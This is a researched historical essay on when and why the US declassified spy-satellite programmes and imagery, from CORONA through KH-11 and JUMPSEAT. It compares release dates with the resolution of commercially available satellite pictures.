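The CIA's own historians also had to wait for a decision on declassification. David Gries, who ran the agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence, had planned a public conference on satellite intelligence for February 1994, with a book of declassified documents and the first public showing of *A Point in Time*. Ruffner wrote that by June the conference was "dead in the water", because the intelligence agencies' lawyers had decided that only the president, not the Director of Central Intelligence, could declassify a satellite system.

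In January 1995, a few weeks before the order, Gries explained the delay in the Los Angeles Times article *Spy Satellite Photos Rich in Data Likely to Be Released*. He said government lawyers wanted to be certain that the CIA would keep its legal power to classify newer photographs. He also blamed a "cultural bias" towards secrecy in the agency, and insisted that the old pictures revealed nothing important to national security. The newspaper reported that opponents feared a "slippery slope" towards revealing what modern satellites could do, the same argument Helms had made in the 1970s. James Woolsey, who had succeeded Gates as Director of Central Intelligence and had urged Clinton to release the pictures, told the newspaper that what remained was "a matter of time and getting the paperwork done".

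Gore took over the matter in the White House. The administration was already drafting a general order on declassifying records after 25 years, which might have included CORONA. Gore instead pressed for a separate order on the photographs. Ruffner doesn't explain why, but a short order about obsolete satellites presumably needed less negotiation than new rules for all government secrets. The separate order also released the photographs from CORONA's last two years, which were still less than 25 years old in February 1995.

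### Executive Order 12951

Clinton signed *Executive Order 12951* on 22 February 1995, and Gore announced it at CIA headquarters two days later. The order is about a page long, and much of it concerns pictures that it did not release.

The 1995 executive order aimed to release "certain scientifically or environmentally useful imagery" in a way consistent with national security. Section 1 gave the intelligence agencies 18 months to transfer the pictures from three early satellite programmes to the National Archives, with a copy for the United States Geological Survey. Each picture would be declassified on transfer. The collection contained more than 800,000 images taken between 1960 and 1972, on at least 2.1 million feet of film in some 39,000 canisters.

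Section 2 covers pictures from every other American reconnaissance satellite. They "shall be kept secret in the interests of national defense and foreign policy" until the Director of Central Intelligence decides otherwise. The director had to set up periodic reviews, in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Defense, with the aim of releasing as much as possible. For other obsolete film-return satellites that had photographed broad areas, which in practice meant HEXAGON, the order set a five-year deadline for the review but did not require the director to release anything. For any other satellite, he could decide whether it was obsolete and when to review its pictures. He had to report to the president each year.

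Section 3 answered the lawyers' worry about the Freedom of Information Act. That act lets the government withhold information that an executive order keeps secret in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, and section 2 uses the same wording. Section 3 makes this order the only one that governs the release of satellite pictures under the act. On its face, somebody who asked for a HEXAGON photograph from 1971 could not argue that the general 25-year rule entitled them to it. Separating CORONA from the general order therefore let Gore get the early pictures out quickly and gave the intelligence agencies a firmer legal hold on all the later ones.

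Section 3 also states that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. Section 4 defines "imagery" as the satellite's pictures and the data on its position when it took them.

At the ceremony, Admiral William Studeman, acting Director of Central Intelligence after Woolsey's resignation, defended the same division between old and new systems. He called the early satellites obsolete and argued that the government should release such material once its secrets were no longer critical. But he warned that an adversary who knows more about a current system can counter it faster and more cheaply (Studeman (1995), in *ADCI Speech 2/24/95*).

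The CIA released four CORONA pictures that day. Two showed Soviet airfields, one of them the first target the programme photographed, and the other two showed a volcano in Kamchatka and the Aral Sea. Studeman and Gore stood beside a CORONA camera, which the Smithsonian was finally going to receive.

### Releasing the satellites as well as the pictures

The public could soon buy prints of the photographs, but the order left most of CORONA's programme data classified. Its definition of imagery did not cover camera designs, budgets, contracts or the reports analysts had written from the photographs, so the CIA could not yet publish memos about the satellites.

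This was awkward for Ruffner, who needed to publish a book of such memos in time for the conference, which the CIA had moved to May 1995. The agency had no procedure for declassifying CORONA documents. Reviewers from several offices spent two weeks in March going through his selection line by line. All had worked on declassification before, but none had released anything about satellites. They also had to watch for other secrets in the same papers, including material from the U-2 spy plane, whose photographs were still classified.

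The NRO also wanted to declassify most of the data about the programme. Its director, Jeffrey Harris, asked Studeman for permission on 14 April in a memo, *Release of the CORONA, ARGON, and LANYARD Programmatic Data* (1995). He argued that most of the information was no longer sensitive and would make the pictures more useful, and that releasing the pictures had already revealed some of it, which made it "almost impossible to continue blanket protection". Studeman agreed five days later, citing his authority under a national security directive.

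Harris's last argument gives some support to the officials who had feared a slippery slope, since one release had made the next harder to refuse. But the effect on the NRO was limited. Harris proposed to withhold whatever was still sensitive, and his staff wrote the *Guidelines for Review of Programmatic Data* to help identify it. Reviewers had to consider how advanced the technology was, whether the material revealed methods that intelligence agencies still used, whether releasing it would cause trouble with foreign governments, and whether it was old enough to have lost its importance.

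Under these rules, the NRO continued to protect details of CORONA's cover stories, its security plans and the network that controlled the satellites. It also kept secret that Kodak had covertly processed the film. The guidelines explain that if the connection came out, the company might lose customers and become reluctant to take secret contracts again.

Senior CIA officials again worried about setting a precedent for Freedom of Information Act requests when Ruffner's book reached them in late April. Brian Latell, who had replaced Gries, persuaded them that publishing it would do no harm, and Studeman approved it on 7 May. The CIA handed out 600 copies when the conference opened on 23 May, and showed *A Point in Time* to the public for the first time, 23 years after making it. The NRO then released about 38,000 pages of programme records in November 1997, according to its *Additional Early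 Photo Satellite Records Declassified* (1997).

### What was missing, and what scientists did with the rest

Even before Clinton signed the order, some experts were disappointed that it left out the KH-8, the sharper of the two GAMBIT cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper also pointed out that the order covered only photographs, not the software the CIA had developed for studying them, which could be useful elsewhere. One program compared two pictures of the same place to show what had changed, and the agency was already adapting it to help doctors find breast cancer in mammograms.

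The early pictures were useful to environmental scientists mainly as a baseline for measuring later change. The CIA's picture of the Aral Sea combined 17 CORONA photographs from August 1962 and covered about 210 by 230 nautical miles. Comparing it with a civilian weather satellite's image from August 1994 shows how far the shoreline had retreated as farmers took the water for irrigation. McDonald cited estimates that the sea had lost water equal to one and a half times the volume of Lake Erie in about thirty years.

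In 1998, Robert Bindschadler and Patricia Vornberger used declassified photographs to trace changes in the West Antarctic ice sheet since 1963. They showed that the edges of its fast-moving ice streams had shifted. Baker and Zall recall that many experts had doubted this until they saw the pictures.

The MEDEA scientists also persuaded the agencies to release some much newer pictures, and by 1999 the public could see thousands of them. Engineers had first blurred the pictures to a resolution of 1 metre, using a method meant to stop anyone from recovering the original detail. This let the agencies share the pictures without revealing how much detail a modern satellite could capture.

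### Did commercial pictures matter?

Ruffner attributes the release to the end of the Cold War, the age of the satellites, interest from Congress and the environmental scientists, and a good deal of persistence by officials. The public statements give similar reasons. In the White House's *Vice President Joins CIA Director to Declassify Satellite Imagery* (1995), Gore argued that the country no longer faced a large-scale war with the former Soviet Union and could turn its old intelligence to new threats, such as the loss of forests and global warming. The NRO's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995) credits a study of the security risks after the Cold War and of the pictures' possible uses. Ruffner does not mention commercial imagery, and neither the two statements nor Studeman's speech mentions the French or Russian satellite pictures then on sale.

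Announcements like these are written to make a decision look good, so an omission from them would not prove much by itself. The same omission by Ruffner is stronger evidence, because he was writing for the CIA's own journal and describes the internal objections in some detail.

The best evidence on the other side is McDonald's report that the Classification Review Task Force considered the technology of the earliest satellites fairly unsophisticated by the standards of both the intelligence agencies and "what is becoming available in the commercial market". He adds that other security concerns no longer seemed relevant to such old pictures, and that Woolsey therefore urged the president to act. In its 1995 guidelines, the NRO likewise told reviewers to ask whether a piece of CORONA equipment was "common and without sensitivity because it reflects commercial off-the-shelf products".

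So officials did consider the market when judging whether a release would do harm. It was one of several reasons they decided it would not, along with the age of the satellites and the disappearance of the Soviet Union. This fits the modest version of the popular account, since the push for release came from Gore, who had asked for the data in 1990 for environmental research, and from the CIA's historians, who wanted to tell the story of a programme they were proud of. Without Gore and the historians, the task force's opinion of CORONA's technology might have led only to easier access for soldiers.

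Commercial satellites had not caught up with CORONA by 1995, so it is much harder to argue that they had made the secret pointless. McDonald mentions French and Russian pictures to show how good CORONA was. Its best photographs showed objects about 6 feet (1.8 metres) across, while the French company SPOT was selling pictures with a resolution of 10 metres and the Russian ones were generally no better than 2.5 metres. The government was releasing sharper pictures than almost anyone could buy. The task force referred to what was "becoming available", so it may have been thinking of the better satellites that companies were planning, but in that case it acted before their pictures were on sale.

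Those new satellites could not have replaced the archive, however sharp their cameras, because they could not photograph the Earth as it was in the 1960s. Gore said at the ceremony that the spy satellites had recorded the Earth's environmental history at least a decade before any country launched a satellite to study the planet's resources.

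## Did releases follow the dates at which commercial satellites caught up?

Releases mostly did not follow those dates. The government released some pictures decades after the public could buy equally sharp ones, and others several years before the public could. The release date and the date companies caught up were closest for the KH-7 pictures, which came out in 2002. But officials had approved that release two years earlier, when no company could quite match the pictures' sharpness.

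### What the public could buy

The American government sold the first civilian satellite pictures, taken by Landsat, which NASA launched in July 1972. Anyone could order them. Their resolution was about 80 metres, enough to show forests and farmland but nothing as small as an aircraft. The French satellite SPOT reached 10 metres in 1986. A year later the Soviet Union began selling photographs from its film-return satellites at about 5 metres. By 1992 Russian sellers were advertising 2 metres, but McDonald wrote in 1995 that Russian pictures were generally no better than 2.5 metres.

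American companies then took the lead. IKONOS launched in September 1999. J. Stapleton Roy, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, gave its resolution as 0.82 metres in a memo to the Secretary of State, *Declassification of Old Satellite Imagery* (Roy, 2000). The other figures below are rounded from those the operators published.

| On sale from | Satellite | Best resolution |
|---|---|---|
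| 1972 | Landsat 1 (American government) | about 80 m |
| 1986 | SPOT 1 (France) | 10 m |
| 1987 | Soviet film-return satellites | about 5 m |
| 1992 | Russian film-return satellites | about 2 m |
| 2000 | IKONOS (launched 1999) | 0.82 m |
| 2002 | QuickBird (launched 2001) | about 0.6 m |
| 2007 | WorldView-1 | 0.5 m |
| 2015 | WorldView-3 (launched 2014) | about 0.3 m |

According to published specifications, the sharpest images that customers can routinely order in 2026 still have a resolution of about 0.3 metres. Some operators advertise 0.15 metres, but they produce those images by running software on coarser ones. In March 2025 Albedo, an American start-up, launched a satellite designed for 0.1 metres, but that doesn't show that customers can buy images at that resolution.

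These dates are probably too early, because they come from comparing pixel size directly with film resolution. Engineers test a film camera by photographing pairs of dark and light bars, and the width of the narrowest pair they can separate is the camera's resolution. A digital camera needs at least two pixels to record such a pair, one for each bar, so QuickBird's 0.6-metre pixels are equivalent to a film resolution of 1.2 metres at best. Roy nevertheless compared the two measures directly, and the comparison that follows does too.

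### The dates side by side

The table below is an original comparison. Most of the secret systems' resolutions and dates come from Richelson, and the figures for HEXAGON's mapping camera come from the USGS's *Declassified Satellite Imagery*. The KH-8 figure is much less reliable because it comes from a contributor to an online forum thread, *KH-7 GAMBIT-1 / KH-8 GAMBIT-3 / KH-9 HEXAGON*, who gives 4.5 inches for a mission launched in March 1976. The lag is the number of years between the secret camera reaching its resolution and the public being able to buy images of the same resolution.

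| Secret pictures | Resolution | Year reached | Commercial match | Lag | Pictures released | Release compared with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGON (KH-5) | 460 ft (140 m) | 1962 | 1972, Landsat | 10 years | 1995 | 23 years after |
| CORONA, first camera (KH-1) | 40 ft (12 m) | 1960 | 1986, SPOT | 26 years | 1995 | 9 years after |
| CORONA, last camera (KH-4B) | 6 ft (1.8 m) | 1967 | 2000, IKONOS (Russian film came close in 1992) | 33 years | 1995 | 5 years before |
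| LANYARD (KH-6) | 4–6 ft (1.2–1.8 m) | 1963 | 2000, IKONOS | 37 years | 1995 | 5 years before |
| GAMBIT (KH-7) | 2 ft (0.6 m) | 1966 | 2002, QuickBird | 36 years | 2002 | Same year |
| HEXAGON mapping camera | 20–30 ft (6–9 m) | 1973 | 1987, Soviet film | 14 years | 2002 | 15 years after |
| HEXAGON main camera (KH-9) | 1–2 ft (0.3–0.6 m) | 1971 or later | 2002 for 2 ft, 2015 for 1 ft | At least 31 years | 2011–12 | After the match for 2 ft, before it for 1 ft |
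| GAMBIT (KH-8) | 4.5 in (0.11 m) | 1976 | None in general sale | 50 years so far | Samples only, 2011–12 | Before any match |

ARGON fits the popular account worst. From 1972, anyone in the world could buy Landsat pictures, which were sharper than ARGON's, yet the government kept the ARGON film secret for another 23 years. It released the pictures from HEXAGON's mapping camera 15 years after the Soviet Union started selling better ones. If the sale of equally good pictures were enough to end the secrecy, both sets should have come out much earlier.

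Clinton released the pictures from LANYARD and the last CORONA camera, KH-4B, five years before IKONOS could match them. If we count the Russian film of 1992 as a match for KH-4B, the release came three years after it, which fits the popular account better. But that means treating 2 metres as close enough to 1.8, and trusting the sellers' best figure over McDonald's.

The table's eight rows reflect only about three decisions, because officials released the first four sets of pictures in a single order and approved KH-7 and the mapping camera together. Secret pictures came out in roughly ascending order of sharpness, and commercial pictures got sharper over the same years. These trends would appear to move together even if they were unrelated, and three decisions are far too few to tell whether one caused the other.

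Leaving aside the KH-8 samples, the sharpest pictures in each release were somewhat better than anything on sale when officials decided, by a factor of about two at most. In 1995 they released pictures with a resolution of 1.2 to 1.8 metres, when the best Russian film offered 2. In 2000 they approved 0.6 metres, when IKONOS offered 0.82. By 2011 companies were selling pictures at 0.5 metres, and HEXAGON's main camera had reached 0.3 to 0.6. Officials went past what the market offered each time, so it was not a strict limit on what they could release, but it may have been a loose one. Testing that would require seeing what officials wrote while they were deciding, and the papers on GAMBIT and HEXAGON are the best place to look.

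### Seven months that became fourteen years

Executive Order 12951 had required a review of the HEXAGON pictures within five years. In December 1996 George Tenet, the acting Director of Central Intelligence, told the agencies that a panel would carry it out. Keith Hall, who was about to become the NRO's director, wanted to move faster and release more. In the NRO's *HEXAGON and GAMBIT Declassification Initiative* (March 1997), he told the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which managed satellite pictures, that he planned to declassify suitable parts of both programmes "this year". He proposed a ceremony in October, just before the NRO's Family Day, and a scholarly conference in 1998, both of which could help mark the fiftieth anniversaries of the Air Force and the CIA. He considered sample pictures essential to the initiative.

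The CIA's *Declassification of KH-7, and -9 Technology* (1997), a summary that Tenet received in August, gives the anniversaries as the first motive and a wish to highlight the role of satellite pictures in the Cold War as the second. Neither Hall's proposal nor the legible part of this summary mentions commercial satellites.

The guidelines that Hall sent with his formal request in June, the NRO's *Declassification Authority for Select Programmatic Materials* (1997), do take the commercial market into account. They repeated the CORONA reviewers' question about whether a piece of equipment was an ordinary commercial product. They also protected anything that would "substantially reduce the investment" a foreign power needed to build a similar satellite. The August summary restated this as an instruction for the NRO to withhold technology "not currently available to adversaries". Adversaries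 could buy pictures from a company that sold them to everyone, but they wouldn't get the design of its camera. Commercial satellites could therefore make an old photograph harmless while the drawings of the lens that took it stayed sensitive.

The plan stalled even though the summary recommended approval and the committee that advised on security for satellite pictures was comfortable with it. Richelson mainly blames the sharpness of the KH-8 and KH-9 pictures. Some officials also objected to releasing any picture of a target in Israel.

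The papers support Richelson's claim about sharpness less firmly than his claim about Israel. His evidence is a letter that Tenet wrote in September 1998 to Edward Abington, the acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau. Abington had suggested putting off a decision on some of the KH-9 film, and Richelson thinks this was "almost certainly" because the main camera's pictures were sharper than anything the public could see. But in the unredacted part of the letter (CIA, 1998), Tenet mentions only "potential foreign sensitivities" and the need for the intelligence agencies to make an assessment first. Foreign governments may well have been sensitive because the pictures were so sharp, so Richelson could easily be right. But this is still an inference, and the idea that the market limited what could be released depends heavily on it.

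Abington (1998) argued in his letter that the government could release all the mapping film at once without risk, and probably the KH-7 film too, with an exception that the censor has removed. He also saw an advantage in doing so, because if foreign governments did not react in an extreme way to the old pictures, officials could be confident that they would not have to restrict commercial imaging. He saw the release as a way to protect the American satellite companies, which is nearly the reverse of the popular account.

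He also preferred releasing whole collections to picking through them, because a government that held back only the pictures that worried it would be asking other countries to accept "security risks that we are not prepared to incur ourselves". A month later, the CIA reluctantly agreed to a complete release of KH-7. According to a CIA (1998) memo, two regional divisions of its clandestine service still objected, and this "case-specific acquiescence" set no precedent for any other satellite. Richelson suspects that one of the divisions dealt with Israel.

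After that the obstacle was partly money. NIMA's *Declassification of KH-7 and KH-9 Mapping (Frame) Camera Imagery* (2000) reported in January that the review had found no opposition to releasing KH-7, but that NIMA had kept its plan "intentionally vague" because it did not know who would pay. Senator Bob Kerrey then found the funds through a scheme called "Imagery for Citizens". Joan Dempsey, Tenet's deputy for managing the intelligence agencies, explained in *Declassification of KH-7 and KH-9 Mapping (Frame) Camera Imagery* (Dempsey 2000) that reviewers had checked only selected frames, to address particular worries. In March, according to the CIA's *KH-7 and KH-9 Declassification* (2000), Tenet told NIMA to go ahead and to set out the risks clearly, and cited the public's current interest in such pictures.

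Roy's memo of June 2000 then asked Secretary of State Madeleine Albright to sign. It contains the clearest statement in these papers that a commercial satellite helped bring about the release of secret pictures. Roy reported that the intelligence agencies almost unanimously supported releasing the KH-7 pictures. He gave two reasons for release: the film was more than thirty years old, and it resembled the "current and well-received" pictures from IKONOS. He knew that KH-7's best pictures were slightly sharper than those from IKONOS. He also pointed out that foreign governments had not reacted badly to commercial pictures of similar quality. Faga had made a similar argument about the NRO's name in 1992. For both men, commercial imaging mattered at least partly because it showed what other countries would tolerate.

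Pictures of Israel were left out because a law forbade the government to release any sharper than those foreign companies sold, which in 2000 meant a resolution limit of 2 metres. Albright approved the rest on 16 June, and Dempsey recommended final approval in August in *Declassification of KH-7/9 Imagery* (2000).

On 25 October 2000, Tenet approved the release of descriptions of the KH-7 and mapping cameras and most of their pictures. He did not release the names GAMBIT and HEXAGON, the KH-8 pictures or those from HEXAGON's main camera. The film, which NIMA said held about 50,000 images from the two systems, did not reach the National Archives until 20 September 2002. QuickBird went into orbit between those dates, so the table shows KH-7 as a perfect fit, but Tenet had made his decision a year before the launch.

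### The second attempt

The rest was not released until another NRO anniversary, its fiftieth, in 2011. In April 2010 Bruce Carlson, the NRO's director, asked the Director of National Intelligence, whose post had replaced Tenet's as head of the intelligence agencies, to agree to the release of both programmes. The NRO's *Declassification of GAMBIT and HEXAGON Imaging Systems and Selected Programmatic Data* (2010) lists his reasons as President Obama's policy on transparency, the achievements the public would learn about, morale in the agencies, and the coming anniversary. He attached a new study of the risks. The readable text does not mention commercial satellites, though by then companies had been selling half-metre pictures for three years.

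In July David Gompert, the acting Director of National Intelligence, declassified the programmes' names but ruled that everything else would stay secret until a formal review. Carlson objected that this intruded on his authority. In September Gompert's successor, James Clapper, agreed that the NRO should make the remaining decisions itself.

Carlson approved a phased release on 2 June 2011 in the NRO's *Decision to Declassify GAMBIT and HEXAGON Programs* (2011). The NRO timed its announcement for the anniversary gala on 17 September. The agency promised Congress that it would keep protecting anything that would reveal facts about later satellites or partnerships with other countries. The decision did not cover the film, so the histories released that month were mostly without pictures.

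Some pictures followed in December and January. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, was unimpressed. Its *Some Historical Intelligence Satellite Imagery Declassified* reported that the January pictures appeared only inside posters for a museum display, and quoted the historian Dwayne Day's view that the government had "undoubtedly" degraded them to hide what the cameras could do. It also noted that the work Hall had scheduled for seven months had taken fourteen years.

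The government eventually released nearly all of the HEXAGON pictures. The USGS received 14,000 rolls of film containing more than 670,000 scenes. It dates their declassification to 2011, although another entry in its catalogue gives 2012. Its three collections of declassified satellite film cover CORONA and its contemporaries, as well as KH-7 and both HEXAGON cameras. They include nothing from KH-8, whose pictures no company has matched.

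### Two cameras on one satellite

HEXAGON comes close to an experiment, because twelve of its missions between 1973 and 1980 carried two kinds of camera. The mapping camera, used to fix the exact position of places on the ground, had a resolution of 20 to 30 feet. The main camera, used for intelligence, had a resolution of 1 to 2 feet. The same officials reviewed both sets of pictures, but the government released the mapping pictures in 2002 and the main camera's about a decade later. Age cannot explain the difference, because both cameras took their pictures on the same flights.

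The obvious explanation is the difference in detail between the two cameras' pictures. By 2000, customers could already buy images that showed everything visible in the mapping pictures. Roy wrote that global coverage of similar quality had existed for over fifteen years, and that releasing the film would extend it back to 1973 for environmental scientists. But customers could not yet buy anything like the main camera's best pictures.

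But detail wasn't the only difference between the cameras. Intelligence officers had chosen the main camera's targets, and revealing those choices can embarrass a government even if the pictures are blurred. The main camera also produced more than twenty times as many scenes, which made a review slower and more expensive. Its sharpest pictures resembled those from later satellites, so they might have helped an analyst guess at current capabilities. HEXAGON is good evidence that something other than age held the main camera's pictures back, most likely their detail. It can't show that officials were comparing the film with IKONOS in particular.

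### Age, anniversaries and a request

Across the whole set of satellites, the time since a programme ended predicts its release rather well. Richelson calculated that interval as 22 years for the mapping camera, 25 for HEXAGON as a whole, 27 for GAMBIT and up to 38 for QUILL, the experimental radar satellite. For CORONA it was 23. Up to 2012, no intelligence satellite was declassified less than two decades after it stopped flying. The NRO declassified the JUMPSEAT eavesdropping satellites in December 2025, after about 19 years. By contrast, the photographic releases came anywhere from five years before commercial satellites caught up to 23 years after.

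The Navy's research laboratory developed two series of satellites, GRAB and POPPY, that picked up signals from Soviet radars and took no photographs. The government declassified GRAB in 1998, after 36 years, and POPPY in 2005, after 28. No company sold anything similar at either date. If the government could declassify these programmes on much the same timetable as the camera satellites without any commercial rival, then commercial rivals were not necessary for declassifying the camera satellites either. The government did release less about GRAB and POPPY, and far less of what they had collected. That might reflect the lack of a commercial equivalent, or only the greater sensitivity of eavesdropping.

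Age was neither sufficient nor always necessary for declassification. The NRO's *Review and Redaction Guide For Automatic Declassification Of 25-Year-Old Information* (2008) states that much of the agency's technology remained sensitive even after 25 years. But in March 1973 the Air Force declassified data from the NRO's weather satellites while they were still in use. John McLucas, the NRO's director, had wanted to hide the earlier secret launches by calling the next satellite the first operational one and describing its predecessors as research. Other Air Force officers disliked this cover story, and he dropped it. He later acknowledged the satellites themselves, because forces in Vietnam were using them and civilian agencies wanted the data. Civilian satellites had been photographing clouds since 1960, so this release fits the idea that officials declassified what the public could already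 see, but the reason they gave was that other people needed the pictures.

Anniversaries explain the timing of several releases better than either age or the market. The Naval Research Laboratory asked for GRAB's release in September 1997 because the laboratory would soon turn 75, and the NRO released GAMBIT and HEXAGON for its own fiftieth anniversary. An anniversary gives officials a deadline and a reason to spend staff time on old files, but they may still think a release is unsafe. Hall tied his 1997 plan to two fiftieth anniversaries, and the pictures were still classified after both had passed.

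POPPY's release took eight years for reasons that had nothing to do with anyone catching up, and it shows how much can depend on somebody continuing to push. Kenneth Minihan, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, proposed the release in August 1997. He argued that the government had already admitted to collecting signals from space, so it could start disclosing old systems. Hall agreed. But they doubted that they could get POPPY approved in time for the laboratory's anniversary, so in the spring of 1998 they separated it from GRAB, which Tenet's deputy approved within weeks. The files show no further work on POPPY until January 2003, when the National Security Agency took it up again. The head of the CIA approved its release in August 2005.

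QUILL's release took only a public request, but the timing of the request mattered. When somebody asked for the satellite's records in 1999, the NRO refused to confirm or deny that it had existed. In June 2008 the agency declassified its use of radar satellites without announcing it publicly. When the NRO received another request in 2009, it found no legal grounds to refuse. Officials acknowledged the satellite that November and released its history in July 2012.

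### What outsiders could already see

In some cases officials did say that they were giving up a secret because outsiders already knew it. The clearest example is the December 1996 decision to start acknowledging the NRO's launches. In *NRO Launch Declassified*, Hall (1996) told the staff that the decision "officially acknowledges something which is already obvious". The first launch under the new policy was from Vandenberg, California, on 20 December. In a press release, the NRO (1996) called it the first reconnaissance launch the government had acknowledged in advance.

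Even here, outsiders' knowledge was only part of the reason. An NRO (1996) message to managers described a "calculated risk management decision" that took account of openly available information. It also cited pressure from the administration and Congress for more openness, and a review panel's call for "aggressive action" on declassification. The Air Force had been giving outsiders the same clues about its launches since the early 1960s, but people with influence did not start to complain until the 1990s.

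Amateurs were already doing much more than spotting launches. In August 1996 Allen Thomson posted *Counting spysats* (Thomson, 1996) to an internet discussion group. The Director of Central Intelligence, John Deutch, had reportedly told senators that the NRO's total budget had to stay secret, or hostile countries could work out how many satellites it planned to launch and of what kinds. Thomson called this claim "incredibly foolish". The new launch policy still kept the satellites' purposes, capabilities and operations classified, and the NRO told its staff not to discuss them even where they were evident.

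The NRO took much longer to acknowledge the ground stations that receive the satellites' data. In 1980 the scholar Desmond Ball published a book on the American installations in Australia, and in 1988 he published another on the one at Pine Gap. The NRO acknowledged its presence there in October 2008, as well as its stations at Menwith Hill in England and in Virginia, Colorado and New Mexico. The press had already reported on all five. The agency planned no publicity, kept the stations' histories and the locations of its other sites secret, and made every employee take a training course on what they could now say.

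JUMPSEAT, the most recent case, was an open secret for even longer. Its satellites intercepted signals from Soviet communications and weapons tests from elongated orbits over the Arctic. The first was launched in 1971 and the NRO stopped using the last in 2006, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO Pulls Back the Veil On Cold War-Era Intelligence Satellite Program*. The public had known of the programme since the 1980s, but Chris Scolese, the NRO's director, didn't sign the declassification until December 2025. The agency announced it on 28 January 2026.

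By then a private company, HawkEye 360, was doing something comparable. Its satellites locate radio transmitters, and the NRO was buying its data. Scolese did not give this as a reason for the disclosure. He wrote that admitting "limited facts" about JUMPSEAT would not harm current or future satellites, and that the agency owed the public some openness about its history. He would consider releasing more "as time and resources permit".

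## What stayed secret after sharp images could be bought?

The government has released very little about how its electro-optical satellites work, although the first, the KH-11, flew half a century ago. When the NRO has declassified other programmes, it has usually done so about two decades or more after their last satellite stopped working. The KH-11 family has never reached that point, because the NRO kept launching improved versions. One launched in 2005 was still operating twenty years later, according to The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance*.

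Officials have released the history of the KH-11 in small pieces. By 2012 they had confirmed its designation and its first launch date, 19 December 1976. They then released its codeword, KENNEN, which had leaked decades earlier and appeared in William Burrows's book *Deep Black*. The Space Review's *Piecing the puzzle by piercing the veil* traces the official use of the name to an NRO brochure and to a memo released in 2017, which gives its meaning in Middle English as "to perceive".

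A much larger release came in November 2021, for the NRO's sixtieth anniversary. *NRO releases collection of previously classified documents*, in Intelligence Community News, reported that it included more than 3,000 documents on the change from film to electronic pictures. Most date from 1969 to 1971. They show how the government chose the CIA's electronic design over an Air Force plan to scan GAMBIT's film in orbit and radio the results home, even though the NRO's executive committee had approved the Air Force plan in April 1971. The documents contain almost nothing about the technology of the satellites that flew.

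In May 2026 OKdiario's *The United States put a spy eye just hundreds of kilometers above* noted that the NRO still did not publish the satellite's resolution, mirror size, mass or orbit. No further release had appeared by early October. The fiftieth anniversary of the first launch falls in December, and the NRO has often timed releases to anniversaries.

### Two leaks and a tweet

Foreign governments learned about the KH-11 much sooner than the American public. In early 1978, little more than a year after the satellite's first launch, William Kampiles sold its manual to a Soviet intelligence officer in Athens for $3,000. The United States sent Kampiles to prison and kept the satellite secret.

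In 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, a civilian analyst in Navy intelligence, gave *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine, three KH-11 photographs of an aircraft carrier under construction at a Soviet shipyard. Readers could see how much detail the satellite captured, but the government again declassified nothing. It prosecuted Morison, who was convicted in 1985 and pardoned by President Clinton in 2001.

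The third disclosure came from President Trump, who on 30 August 2019 posted a picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch. Satellite watchers traced it to a probable descendant of the KH-11. Brumfiel (2022), in *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows*, repeats but could not confirm a Yahoo News account that Trump had seen the picture in his intelligence briefing that morning and asked to keep a copy. An hour later he sent it to more than 60 million followers. The posted image was a photograph of a paper copy, with glare from a lamp or flash in the middle.

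Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite pictures at the Middlebury Institute in California, told Brumfiel that the detail made him think at first that a drone had taken the picture. Marco Langbroek, an amateur satellite tracker in the Netherlands, and Christiaan Triebert, a journalist at *The New York Times*, showed that it came from a satellite. They worked out the time it was taken from the shadows of the towers around the launch pad (Boise State Public Radio, 2019). Langbroek also calculated the angle of view from how squashed the circular pad looked. Both results matched USA 224, a satellite that had flown near the site at 2:14 p.m. local time.

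A common outside estimate of the picture's resolution was about 10 centimetres. The government has not confirmed it, but basic optics gives a similar figure. A perfect telescope can separate details as small as about 1.22 times the wavelength of the light, multiplied by the distance to the target and divided by the width of the mirror. Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* reports that a KH-11's mirror is believed to be 2.4 metres wide, the same as the Hubble Space Telescope's. For green light, such a mirror could separate details of about 7 centimetres from 250 kilometres away and 11 centimetres from 400 kilometres. Haze would make the real pictures somewhat worse.

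The same calculation explains why companies have not caught up. WorldView-3, which takes some of the sharpest pictures on general sale, has a mirror 1.1 metres wide and orbits at about 617 kilometres, so its resolution limit is close to 40 centimetres. Matching USA 224 would take a bigger mirror, a lower orbit or both. A low orbit is expensive to maintain because the satellite must burn fuel to counter drag from the thin upper atmosphere.

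After Trump published the picture, the agencies took three years to release it formally. National Public Radio, Brumfiel's employer, requested the original under the Freedom of Information Act. After a review across the Pentagon, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), NIMA's successor, released the briefing slide in November 2022 with many details blacked out. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, thought Trump had probably acted within his legal rights, since a president has the final say over what is classified.

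Former officials disagreed about how much harm the tweet had done, according to the Lobo Institute's *More than two years after Trump tweeted a classified image of Iran*. Robert Cardillo, who had run the NGA until 2019 and then joined the satellite company Planet, told Brumfiel he thought the spread of commercial pictures had made satellite images less sensitive, and that he had seen the agencies loosen their classification during his career. But he was sure that other countries had studied Trump's picture for clues to what American satellites could do. If Vladimir Putin had posted a Russian one, he said, the United States would have assembled a task force to examine it.

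### What customers still cannot buy

Planet also photographed the Iranian launch site that week. Its picture showed smoke rising from the pad, so the public could have learned of the accident without Trump's disclosure. The secret satellite could show the damage from the explosion in much more detail, which matters to an analyst trying to work out what went wrong or how soon Iran might try again.

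Speed is harder to compare. In June 2025 commercial satellites photographed Russian bombers that Ukrainian drones had destroyed on their airfields, and the images became public within a few days. The Space Review's chronology asserts that American intelligence agencies had better images within hours. That is a reasonable guess, but the NRO keeps its exact response times classified. Publication dates also don't reliably show how fast a company is, because it may deliver a picture to a paying government long before anyone publishes it.

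In signals interception, companies have matched at least one old system. In the memo that declassified JUMPSEAT in December 2025, Scolese acknowledged that commercial signals satellites now have capabilities "comparable if not superior to Jumpseat", according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. The release therefore fits the popular account better than his remarks about openness and history alone would suggest. But he was comparing new satellites with a series that first flew in 1971. The NRO has released nothing that would let anyone outside government compare commercial satellites with the ones that replaced JUMPSEAT.

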